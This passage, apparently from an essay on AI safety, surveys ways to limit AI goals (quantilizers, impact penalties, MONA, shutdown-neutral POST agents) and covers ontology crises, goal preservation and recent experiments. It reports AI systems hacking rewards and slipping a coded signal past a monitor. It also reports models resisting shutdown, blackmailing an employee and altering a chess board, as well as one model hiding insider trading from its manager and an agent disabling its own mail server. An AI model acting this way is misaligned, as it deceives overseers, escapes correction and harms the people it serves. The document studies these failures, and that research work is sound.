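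The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour includes fraud and war, and some of what people do may be safe only because they do it slowly and one at a time.

The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q at 0.1, ten steps can make a harmful sequence up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as it would ordinarily be. Applying the rule once to a whole plan is safer.

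*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers quantilizers, so choosing at random doesn't in itself remove the tendency to seek power. Suppose people at the robot's junction press the shutdown button half the time and go to each of the other five places a tenth of the time. Averaged over all relabellings of the rewards, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 also shuts down half the time, and it enters the hall 30% of the time. A small q largely discards the caution in the human example. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer shuts down 17% of the time and enters the hall 50% of the time, exactly like the patient maximiser.

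A large q makes the agent less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how hard an agent optimises would weaken its planning and execution in general, and probably wouldn't be worth it. For many jobs, though, the top 1% of human performance would be enough.

### Penalties for changing the world

An AI might also lose points for its side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write its utility as

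$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where u is the score for its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact.

In a small world we can define impact by listing every state. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. In its simplest form,

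$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\bigl(0,\; \text{reach}(b,s) - \text{reach}(x,s)\bigr),$$

where S is the set of states, x is the present state, and b is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Here reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Fuller versions give less weight to states that take longer to reach.

For example, a robot might stand on a ring of five squares, with a vase on the square between it and its goal. It can reach the goal in two steps by going through the vase and breaking it, or in three by going the other way. The world has nine possible states, five with the vase broken and four with it whole. Breaking the vase makes the four states with a whole vase permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 4/9. If each step lowers the robot's score by 0.1 and the penalty applies once, the robot takes the longer way whenever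 the penalty's weight μ is above 0.225.

Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation measures changes in what the agent could achieve. It uses a set of n extra goals, which need not resemble anything people want. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for action a in state s is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where Q<sub>i</sub> is how well the agent could do at goal i from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, so the agent pays for acquiring power.

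The two penalties differ if someone is about to switch the robot off. Suppose the extra goals are to reach each of the nine states, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the robot does nothing, it is switched off and can reach none of them. If it disables the switch, it can reach them all, so the second penalty is 1, the highest possible. Relative reachability counts only losses, and the only state the robot can no longer reach is the off state, so that penalty is 1/10.

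Both measures concern what the agent itself could do. A clever agent might keep its own abilities the same while building a second machine with far greater ones. We could extend the penalty to everything the agent builds, but we would then have to define what counts as something the agent built.

Nobody can list the states of the universe, and Armstrong and Levinstein explain why we shouldn't want to compare them exactly. Everything an AI does or fails to do changes where particles end up, and the differences compound with time. A penalty that compared exact arrangements in the distant future might hardly distinguish making a cup of tea from destroying humanity, since almost every particle would be in a different place either way.

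"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests describing the world coarsely, as physicists do to get an entropy that rises. The description would list millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would find it hard to leave them all undisturbed.

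The baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. To make that a real possibility, the start signal could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X means that the signal gets through and V is a complete set of values for the chosen quantities, one possible penalty is

$$R = \max_V \bigl|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\bigr|.$$

Because the penalty compares probabilities, it doesn't apply to accidents the AI couldn't foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and so tips a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction.

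Because R is only the largest difference in probability, an AI could have a huge effect and still keep R small. Suppose that without the AI, the world would end up in one of 1,000 equally likely conditions, all with people in them. The AI kills everyone, and the world ends up in one of 1,000 equally likely conditions without people. No single probability has changed by more than 0.001, so R is 0.001. Adding up the differences instead gives 2, the maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein say that other measures might work better and consider several, including how much evidence an observer would need to tell that the AI had ever been switched on.

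Setting μ is difficult too. The designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI becomes useful. But they might take a million harmless steps and then skip past the safe range to a dangerous value. There might also be no safe range, because even news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy and later AI research.

Armstrong and Levinstein try to get around this with exemptions. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each calculate one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses without the second coordinate, so each AI can give the right answer and still count as having a low impact. Because both are in fact on, the laser gets both coordinates and deflects the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can find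 out that both are on.

### Training for the next step only

The limits so far apply to a goal that someone writes down. A limit on training aims to stop an agent from learning far-sighted schemes in the first place. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without making the agent useless at long tasks. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs more than one step to earn high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

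In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training adjusts each action only to the reward for that step, not to the total for the episode:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}.$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval from an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be later. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer rather than from observed results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

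They tested this in three settings. In two of them the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google:

- **Writing code.** The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured score rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the programs were better.
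- **Judging loans.** The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities and used the tone to decide. A monitor for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. MONA agents did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
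- **Pushing boxes.** On a grid, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. The extra point is worth up to 100 extra steps, but a MONA agent never learned the trick.

The result depends on not basing approval on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The hack returned, with the agent learning to signal nationality to the frozen copy.

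MONA doesn't stop hacks that need only one step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action. MONA will also miss good plans that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which baffled top Go players until they saw how well it worked. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and intend it for AIs whose plans people can't follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also favours short horizons over a general limit on optimisation, because short horizons leave short-term performance intact.

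### Not minding when shutdown comes

A narrower approach leaves the AI's goal as it is and removes only its interest in avoiding shutdown. Several theorems suggest this is hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about the results of tampering with its off button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent decides whether to tamper based on which results it prefers, and many agents expect to do more good if they keep running.

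We might train an AI to dislike tampering with its own shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) considers this a good first aim but hard to achieve reliably, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. An AI is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by pleasing them.

Thornley's own proposal drops a different assumption, that an agent can rank any two options. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. A POST agent may prefer one 30-day life to another, but it has no preference between any 30-day life and any one-day life. In practice, it chooses between the lengths at random.

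People have milder gaps of this kind. Thornley might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of numbers can represent those preferences, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, but mint with chips would need a higher number than plain mint.

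Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent facing uncertainty satisfies what he calls Neutrality+. If two options could lead to the same set of lifetimes, the agent adds up how well it would do given each lifetime for each option, ignoring how likely each lifetime is, and picks the option with the higher sum. For example, suppose the chess robot's owner, if left alone, will switch it off tonight with probability 0.99 and otherwise let it run for 30 days.

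| | Play chess today | Disable the switch today |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown tonight | 99% | 10% |
| Wins if it is shut down tonight | 1 | 0 |
| Wins if it runs for 30 days | 30 | 29 |
| Expected wins | 1.29 | 26.1 |
| Sum under Neutrality+ | 31 | 29 |

An ordinary maximiser disables the switch, but the neutral robot plays chess, because spending time on the switch would mean one fewer game however long it runs.

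Critics worry that an agent with incomplete preferences could make trades that leave it worse off. It might swap chocolate-chip mint ice cream for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than what it started with. To prevent this, it might fill the gaps in its preferences and so begin to care about whether it is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but he points out that designers only need to build an agent that does it.

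To train such agents, researchers run them through the same small world many times without letting them remember earlier runs, and reduce the reward for lifetimes they have already chosen often. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, found that this worked for simple agents in gridworlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried it on more advanced agents and on worlds they hadn't met in training. The agents collected coins, and a button let them delay shutdown. For a coin of value c on run i, an agent earned

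$$\lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where a is how often it had already chosen that lifetime, k is the number of lifetimes available, m is the most it could collect in that lifetime, and λ was 0.9 for the gridworld agents. Suppose there are two lifetimes and an agent has chosen the long one three times running. On the fourth run, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.85, while the short one multiplies it by 1.17.

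Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality as the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of lifetime, so they wanted high entropy. With two lifetimes, the maximum is 1 bit. In 200 new gridworlds, the two kinds of agent they trained scored 0.75 and 0.77, about the entropy of choosing one lifetime 79% of the time and the other 21%. These agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available in their chosen lifetime than agents trained with an ordinary reward. A language model answering questions about similar worlds scored 0.96 for neutrality and always took the best coin available.

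Collecting coins is very different from defending a large project. Another test, which comes closer to the real worry, let language models give something up to influence when shutdown happened. One published summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that, compared with ordinary training, the training reduced the share of answers that did this by 5 to 20 percentage points in four models. Another version reports that the average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. In both versions, the tendency weakened but did not disappear.

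The proposal also protects people only if they notice the harm and switch the agent off in time. Thornley argues that even a POST agent that wanted only paperclips would let people switch it off. But such an agent might still take their land or wreck their climate before anyone did. And because it ignores how its actions change the chance of shutdown, threatening to switch it off if it misbehaves should do little to deter it.

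### Targets with too much and too little

Living things keep many quantities within a range. A body temperature of 45°C is no better than one of 30°C, so an agent with a target of this kind gains nothing by pushing past it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could stick to such targets. The test used four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model replied with one or two numbers and saw the results of everything it had done so far.

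Both models did well at keeping a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often kept both near target for a while and then let one grow far beyond it. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units per step to the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325. The quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target. At that point the model could see that it was earning a few hundred points per step for consumption and losing about 110,000 for excess.

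In another task, more of either quantity was always better but each extra unit counted for less, so the best policy was to balance the two. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with totals of 110 and 120 and put nearly everything into the first, ending with 1,076 and 154. That scored about 254 points under the task's formula, before penalties for imbalance, while an even split would have scored about 337. Explicitly telling the models to balance the two helped, but some runs still failed.

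The runaway behaviour lost the models points, so they weren't exploiting a badly written reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent answers, or fallen back on a habit of maximising when the task became confusing, but they don't claim to know the cause. They found the failures by reading the logs and give no overall failure rate, so we can't say how common these runs were or how newer models would do. The experiments show that a system can have a bounded target and describe it correctly, yet still act as if the target were open-ended.

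### What the limits leave of the two goals

Applied to minimal entropy and the billion-year monument, the same limits have very different effects.

| Limit | Minimal entropy | A monument in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the amount | The AI prevents a fixed amount and then stops | No change, since one monument is already the maximum |
| Deadline of a century | Black holes no longer matter, but sunlight on Earth does | The AI guards the monument for a century |
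| Quantilizer with q at 1% | Better insulation and fewer power stations | Good stone, a fence and an endowment |
| Impact penalty | Only savings too small to notice | No monument, unless the penalty exempts it |
| MONA | Steps that overseers consider thrifty | Steps that overseers consider protective |
| POST | The AI may dim the Sun but lets people switch it off | The AI may confine vandals but lets people switch it off |

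A cap can make the entropy goal quite modest. An AI that had to prevent only 10<sup>15</sup> joules per kelvin of entropy could do it by getting people to use one gigawatt less power for ten years. It wouldn't need to control a star, though it would still want to be sure it had succeeded.

Satisficing helps less with the monument, because there may be no mild plan that is good enough. Suppose the AI accepts any plan with at least a 50% chance of success. If the yearly risk from people stays constant, leaving them alone for a billion years has a far lower chance than that, so the AI has to reject that plan, but it can still choose to remove them, which has a 90% chance. If the risk instead halves every century, leaving them alone easily meets the threshold.

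An impact penalty conflicts with the monument goal because the monument would be dust without the AI, so preserving it is a large impact. The designers could exempt the monument, but the AI would then have to keep it standing for a billion years while leaving everything else much as it would have been. The AI would also have to predict what the world would have been like in its own absence, including whether people would have built another AI. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal failed, people would probably try again.

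MONA suits such distant goals in one respect. Nobody can reward an AI for a result a billion years away, so its training has to rely on someone's judgement of which steps would help, as MONA does. But the AI would then learn to take steps its overseers approve of, and the far-future goal would still be the overseers' rather than its own.

A target range for entropy might protect people better than a cap. Suppose the AI had to keep the entropy that Earth produces from sunlight within 1% of its present rate. Putting a mirror in front of the Sun would miss that target, as would painting the deserts black, so the AI would have no reason to do either. But people's bodies and machines together add less than 0.02% to that rate, so the AI could meet its target with or without them and would have no reason to keep anyone alive.

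## Keeping a goal's meaning fixed as the AI learns and changes

A cap, a deadline or a target range restrains an AI only while the AI's goal keeps its meaning. Over a billion years, an AI would probably revise its theories of physics many times, and at some point it might get the chance to rewrite the goal. Designers also have to get the goal into the AI, which may be harder than writing it down.

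### When the world turns out to contain no souls

Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and discovers that souls don't exist. This is an ontology change, a change in an agent's basic picture of the world that can leave its goal without a clear meaning.

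The same trouble can arise when the goal names something real. In a standard example discussed on Arbital, an AI has to make as much diamond as it can. Its programmers give it a model in which atoms are the smallest objects and define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. The AI then learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. Its new model has no basic object labeled "carbon", so a program that looks for one finds nothing and gives every plan a score of zero. A chemist would identify carbon as any nucleus with six protons. But the AI would still have to decide whether heavier forms of carbon count toward its goal, which its programmers may never have considered.

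One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the AI's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever the AI comes to believe. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, rejects this because people build an AI to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the AI may try to manipulate. He instead proposes translating the goal from the AI's old model of the world to its new one.

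His method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action x moves the world from one state to another with probabilities T<sup>x</sup>, and each state produces observations with probabilities A. A map φ turns every state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

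$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_r \varphi(r \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(r).$$

To find φ, the method also needs a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new one. We can test the pair by taking a new state, translating it into the old model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The reverse trip should work too, and both models should predict the same observations. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the method looks for the maps that minimise

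$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi),$$

where D adds up the KL divergence over all starting states.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation maps the new ends to the old ends, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It maps the new middle place to the old second or third, with a probability of about one half each. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

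With a slightly different goal, the method can favor an outcome the designer might not have intended. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third place from the left, which in the old corridor was also the place next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are different places. The designer may have meant the third place from the left, but the translation gives it a utility of about 0.5 and gives 1 to the place next to the right end.

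The search for φ also gave different results depending on where it started, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. Even with that result, translating the middle place into the old model and back gives the middle place only 28% of the time. He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped it would prompt better ones.

The method gives a definite answer in Tegmark's example, but not one anybody would want. Suppose the old model has four states for a person: living well, living badly, in heaven, and dead but not in heaven. At the next step, people who live well go to heaven and the rest don't, but the AI can't observe the difference. In the new model, everyone simply dies. The best translation treats a dead person as being in heaven with probability 1/2, because favouring either old state would lose more accuracy on the other than it gained. Every death would then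 add half a soul to the AI's score, however the person had lived. The AI would no longer have a reason to encourage church attendance, and it could raise its score immediately by killing people.

De Blanc points out that people go through such crises too, and suggests studying how they cope. Someone who stops believing in souls usually still cares about other people, perhaps because they had always wanted other things for those people besides heaven. An AI with a single, exactly defined goal has no other goals to guide it if that goal stops making sense.

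### Physical quantities change as well

Tegmark made an exception for goals defined only by physical quantities, but one of de Blanc's examples of a crisis is a goal about temperature. An AI that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the AI then learns quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms, because in quantum physics they are neither fundamental nor sharply defined.

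Physicists kept the idea of temperature by redefining it. The modern definition is

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{dS}{dE},$$

so temperature depends on how much entropy a system gains when it takes in a little energy. For the air in a room, this agrees with the older definition. But the magnetic nuclei in a crystal can hold only a limited amount of energy, and close to the limit, extra energy leaves them fewer possible arrangements. The formula then gives a negative temperature. Physicists first produced this state in 1951, and it is hotter than any ordinary object, because heat flows out of it into anything with a positive temperature. An AI that had to make T as low as possible would now have a reason to aim for it, even if its designers had only wanted something cold.

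Entropy depends on how finely the AI describes a system, and its meaning has also changed with physical theory. Before Jacob Bekenstein proposed in the early 1970s that black holes have entropy, physicists generally assumed they had none. An AI built in 1965 to minimise entropy might have expected to eliminate the Sun's entropy by dropping the Sun into a black hole. On the current theory, this would increase total entropy, because the black hole would gain far more entropy than the Sun had.

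Bekenstein's proposal preserved the second law of thermodynamics, which gives physicists a good reason to adopt it but doesn't require an AI to adopt it for its goal. The AI could decide that it had always cared only about the entropy of ordinary matter, and keep filling black holes. Tegmark's exception therefore holds only in a weak form. Entropy is more likely than the soul to have a recognisable successor in a better theory, but an AI may have several successors to choose from, and none of those considered here gives any weight to people.

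### Whether an AI would protect its goal

An AI might also change a clear goal on purpose, by editing its own program. Omohundro and Bostrom expected AIs to avoid this. If an AI that guards a monument considers collecting stamps instead, it can foresee that it would then neglect the monument. It judges that outcome by its current goal, so it keeps the goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that agents keep their goals if they modify themselves only when doing so strictly improves their prospects.

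*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In the paper's model, every action affects the world and also selects the utility function or policy that the agent will use at the next step. The paper compared three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes that changing itself won't change how it chooses. A realistic agent uses its present goal and correctly predicts how its changed self will behave.

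Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each move. A bug lets it send a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it earns 0.5 per move on average and would earn only 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess. With a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring the move it takes to send the command, the three agents would value their options as follows.

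| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes the goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The proof for realistic agents goes step by step. An agent that chooses optimally for its first goal won't hand over to a later self that would choose worse by that goal, because handing over would be a worse choice. The same reasoning then applies to the later self. Everitt and colleagues improve on the 2011 proof by showing that every optimal realistic agent behaves this way, even if it breaks ties at random.

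The hedonistic agent isn't necessarily safer for people. Once it has given itself the highest possible utility, it might not mind being switched off, or it might care only about surviving to enjoy its new goal, in which case anyone who could restore the old goal would be a threat. The realistic agent is also dangerous, because it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its goal. It may also tamper with the chess program to receive rewards without winning, since the theorem covers changes to the agent's goal but not to its inputs.

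The theorem also avoids the problem of ontology change by defining utility over the agent's actions and inputs. As de Blanc noted, the possible inputs stay the same when the agent's picture of the world changes. But an AI with a goal about diamonds could copy its definition of diamond perfectly into every later version of itself and still find that the definition no longer matched anything in its picture of the world.

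### Tegmark's doubt

Tegmark accepts that goal retention sounds plausible, since few people would take a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. But children don't always keep their goals as they grow more intelligent, and Tegmark sees hints that more intelligent people are, if anything, more likely to change their goals as they learn. He also notes that evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people who understand this still use contraceptives. An AI that came to understand itself might likewise find its designers' goal banal and look for loopholes.

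I think the example of contraception supports a different conclusion. Most people never had a goal of spreading their genes, so they don't drop one when they learn about evolution. They want sex, company and sweet food, and Tegmark himself says they feel loyal to those desires. By analogy, an AI would keep whatever goals it had actually learned, which might not be the ones its designers intended.

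Childhood is a better example, but children rarely choose to change their goals as the chess agent could. An AI could also lose its goal through learning, damage or a copying error, even if it wanted to keep it. In the monument example with a yearly reward, a large enough risk of losing the goal would protect people, just as a large enough risk from meteorites would. But the AI would have a reason to make its goal more secure, and if it succeeded, the danger to people could return.

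### The timing problem

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge the standard argument more directly in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality.

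In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her any cake while she still had the goal, so she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time.

This fits the wide-scope interpretation of instrumental rationality, a common view in philosophy. On this view, someone who isn't taking the necessary means to an end can restore coherence either by taking the means or by giving up the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the objection that these two options may not be equally rational.

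A critic on LessWrong replied by adapting another of their examples. Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. The critic argues that she is irrational at that moment, because keeping the goal is as necessary for finishing the wall as paint is.

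Southan and his co-authors anticipated this reply. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure she has no paint tomorrow. But they argue that giving up the goal itself is an exception, because by the time the wall is left unpainted, she no longer has the goal she failed to achieve. The critic answers that her mistake is refusing a necessary means while she still has the goal.

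This answer seems right to me. The argument may also have a gap elsewhere. Chrisoula Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If he is right, Marian could be rational on each day and still irrational over the two days together.

To predict what an AI would do, though, we need to know what it maximises. Suppose it can make ten paperclips a day for two days, and on the first day it can switch its goal to baking cakes without making fewer paperclips that day. If it counts only the first day's paperclips, it scores 10 either way and has no reason to keep its goal. If it counts the paperclips from both days, it scores 20 by keeping the goal and 10 by switching.

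Southan doesn't dispute this. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the online discussion of the paper, he agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and says that he isn't predicting what any AI will do. He also finds it plausible that AIs resembling people or current systems would have preferences that they protect. He claims that instrumental rationality alone doesn't guarantee that every possible superintelligence, however alien, would do the same. Even if he is right, that would be little comfort to people facing an AI that judged the monument's whole future by its present goal. Gallow also found a bias towards keeping one's desires, which is another reason to expect many AIs to protect their goals.

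### How a goal gets in

The proofs assume an agent that already has a goal. When engineers train an AI, they reward certain behaviour, and the goal it learns may differ from the one they intended.

Reward mis-specification occurs when the reward measures the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a 2017 experiment that rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering, much as some agents rewarded for low entropy learned to face away from whatever moved. An AI rewarded whenever a camera showed the monument standing could similarly learn to preserve the camera's image instead of the monument.

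An AI can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In a 2022 experiment, an agent earned reward for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake would do as well as one that valued them only for opening chests. In a new setting with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored chests.

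Both agents were simple by current standards, but the second result matters for far-future goals because no training run lasts a billion years. If an AI earns reward for keeping a monument intact for a week, it could learn to want the monument intact only for that week or forever. Its behaviour in training might be the same in either case. Designers could end up with an AI that plans for the far future when they wanted a short-term guard, or one that stops protecting the monument after a week when they wanted a permanent guard.

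Thorstad grants that some errors of this kind will occur and escape detection. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. He thinks the argument that AIs will disempower humanity requires a far more serious fault, such as giving human disempowerment much too little negative weight, or valuing some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh the harm. An AI that cared only about minimal entropy would have the first fault, because it would give human disempowerment no weight.

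Thorstad doubts that systems that understand language will go wrong so badly. Stuart Russell imagined an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would do this if given the same goal. It said it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad thinks such literal readings are likely only if designers have to code goals as simple formulas. He also expects misgeneralisation to become less common as systems train on a wider range of situations, and notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

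A newer case suggests that following instructions doesn't guarantee common sense. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that was trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have suggested a mild step, such as changing a password, but it disabled its own mail server, apparently without realising that its owner would lose the use of it too. This was far less harmful than giving everyone tumours, but the agent still chose a drastic method when a harmless one was available.

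Understanding an intention is also different from being motivated to act on it. People understand what evolution shaped them to do and use contraceptives anyway. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it, but is weaker evidence of what it would do if it were pursuing a goal of its own. Thorstad himself mentions that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them.

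His objection works better against the fear that an AI will take an instruction too literally. Suppose someone tells an AI to keep the universe's entropy as low as possible. If it understands the request and cares about what the person wants, it will probably ask what they are worried about, and it might suggest better insulation. An AI that had minimal entropy as its final goal could understand equally well that nobody wanted Earth to freeze, but it wouldn't treat that as a reason against freezing it. If this second AI had a reason to seem harmless, both would answer Thorstad's question by saying that freezing Earth was wrong, so their answers wouldn't show which AI was which.

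## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

An AI system's reassuring answers prove little about how it will act, so researchers increasingly give these systems tasks and watch how they do them. Most of these tests use a language model as an agent that can read files and run commands on a computer. Researchers check whether the model uses harmful methods that nobody asked it to use. Few have studied the separate question of whether models have goals about the far future.

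### Blackmail, chess and a chimpanzee

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in fictional companies that planned to replace them. Some models resorted to extortion or leaked information. In one scenario, a model blackmailed an employee over an affair it had learned about from an email. In another 2025 study, researchers told models to beat a powerful chess program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

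In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute accept the finding about o3 but doubt much of the other evidence. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that they were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

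Test scenarios can prompt a model in the same way. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal, as its designers acknowledged. A model that reads such a scenario may simply continue the story it suggests. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, since playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to hurt people.

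Many studies also lack a suitable comparison. Suppose a model is told to finish some maths problems at all costs and also to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes carries on with the maths. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between them just as often. Without testing a harmless conflict like this, we can't tell whether the first model carries on to avoid being shut down or because it has trouble with contradictory instructions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that a later analysis attributed much of the resistance to shutdown in one well-known experiment to ambiguous instructions.

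Researchers who use contrived scenarios can reply that they are testing what a model can do. In one such experiment, a model traded shares on inside information and hid this from its manager. The researchers presented the result as an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how often models would behave this way. That is a reasonable defence, because a real deployment might one day resemble the scenario. Summerfield and colleagues also take the danger seriously, which is why they want better experiments.

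### Whether training for results increases the tendency

If power helps with most goals, training a model to achieve results might make it more inclined to seek power. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, raised this possibility for models trained by reinforcement learning. It introduced InstrumentalEval, a test with 76 tasks covering six kinds of behaviour, including deception, evading shutdown and making copies of oneself. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1.

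*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the test to follow one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for results that a program could check, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

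| Point in training | Share of answers scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

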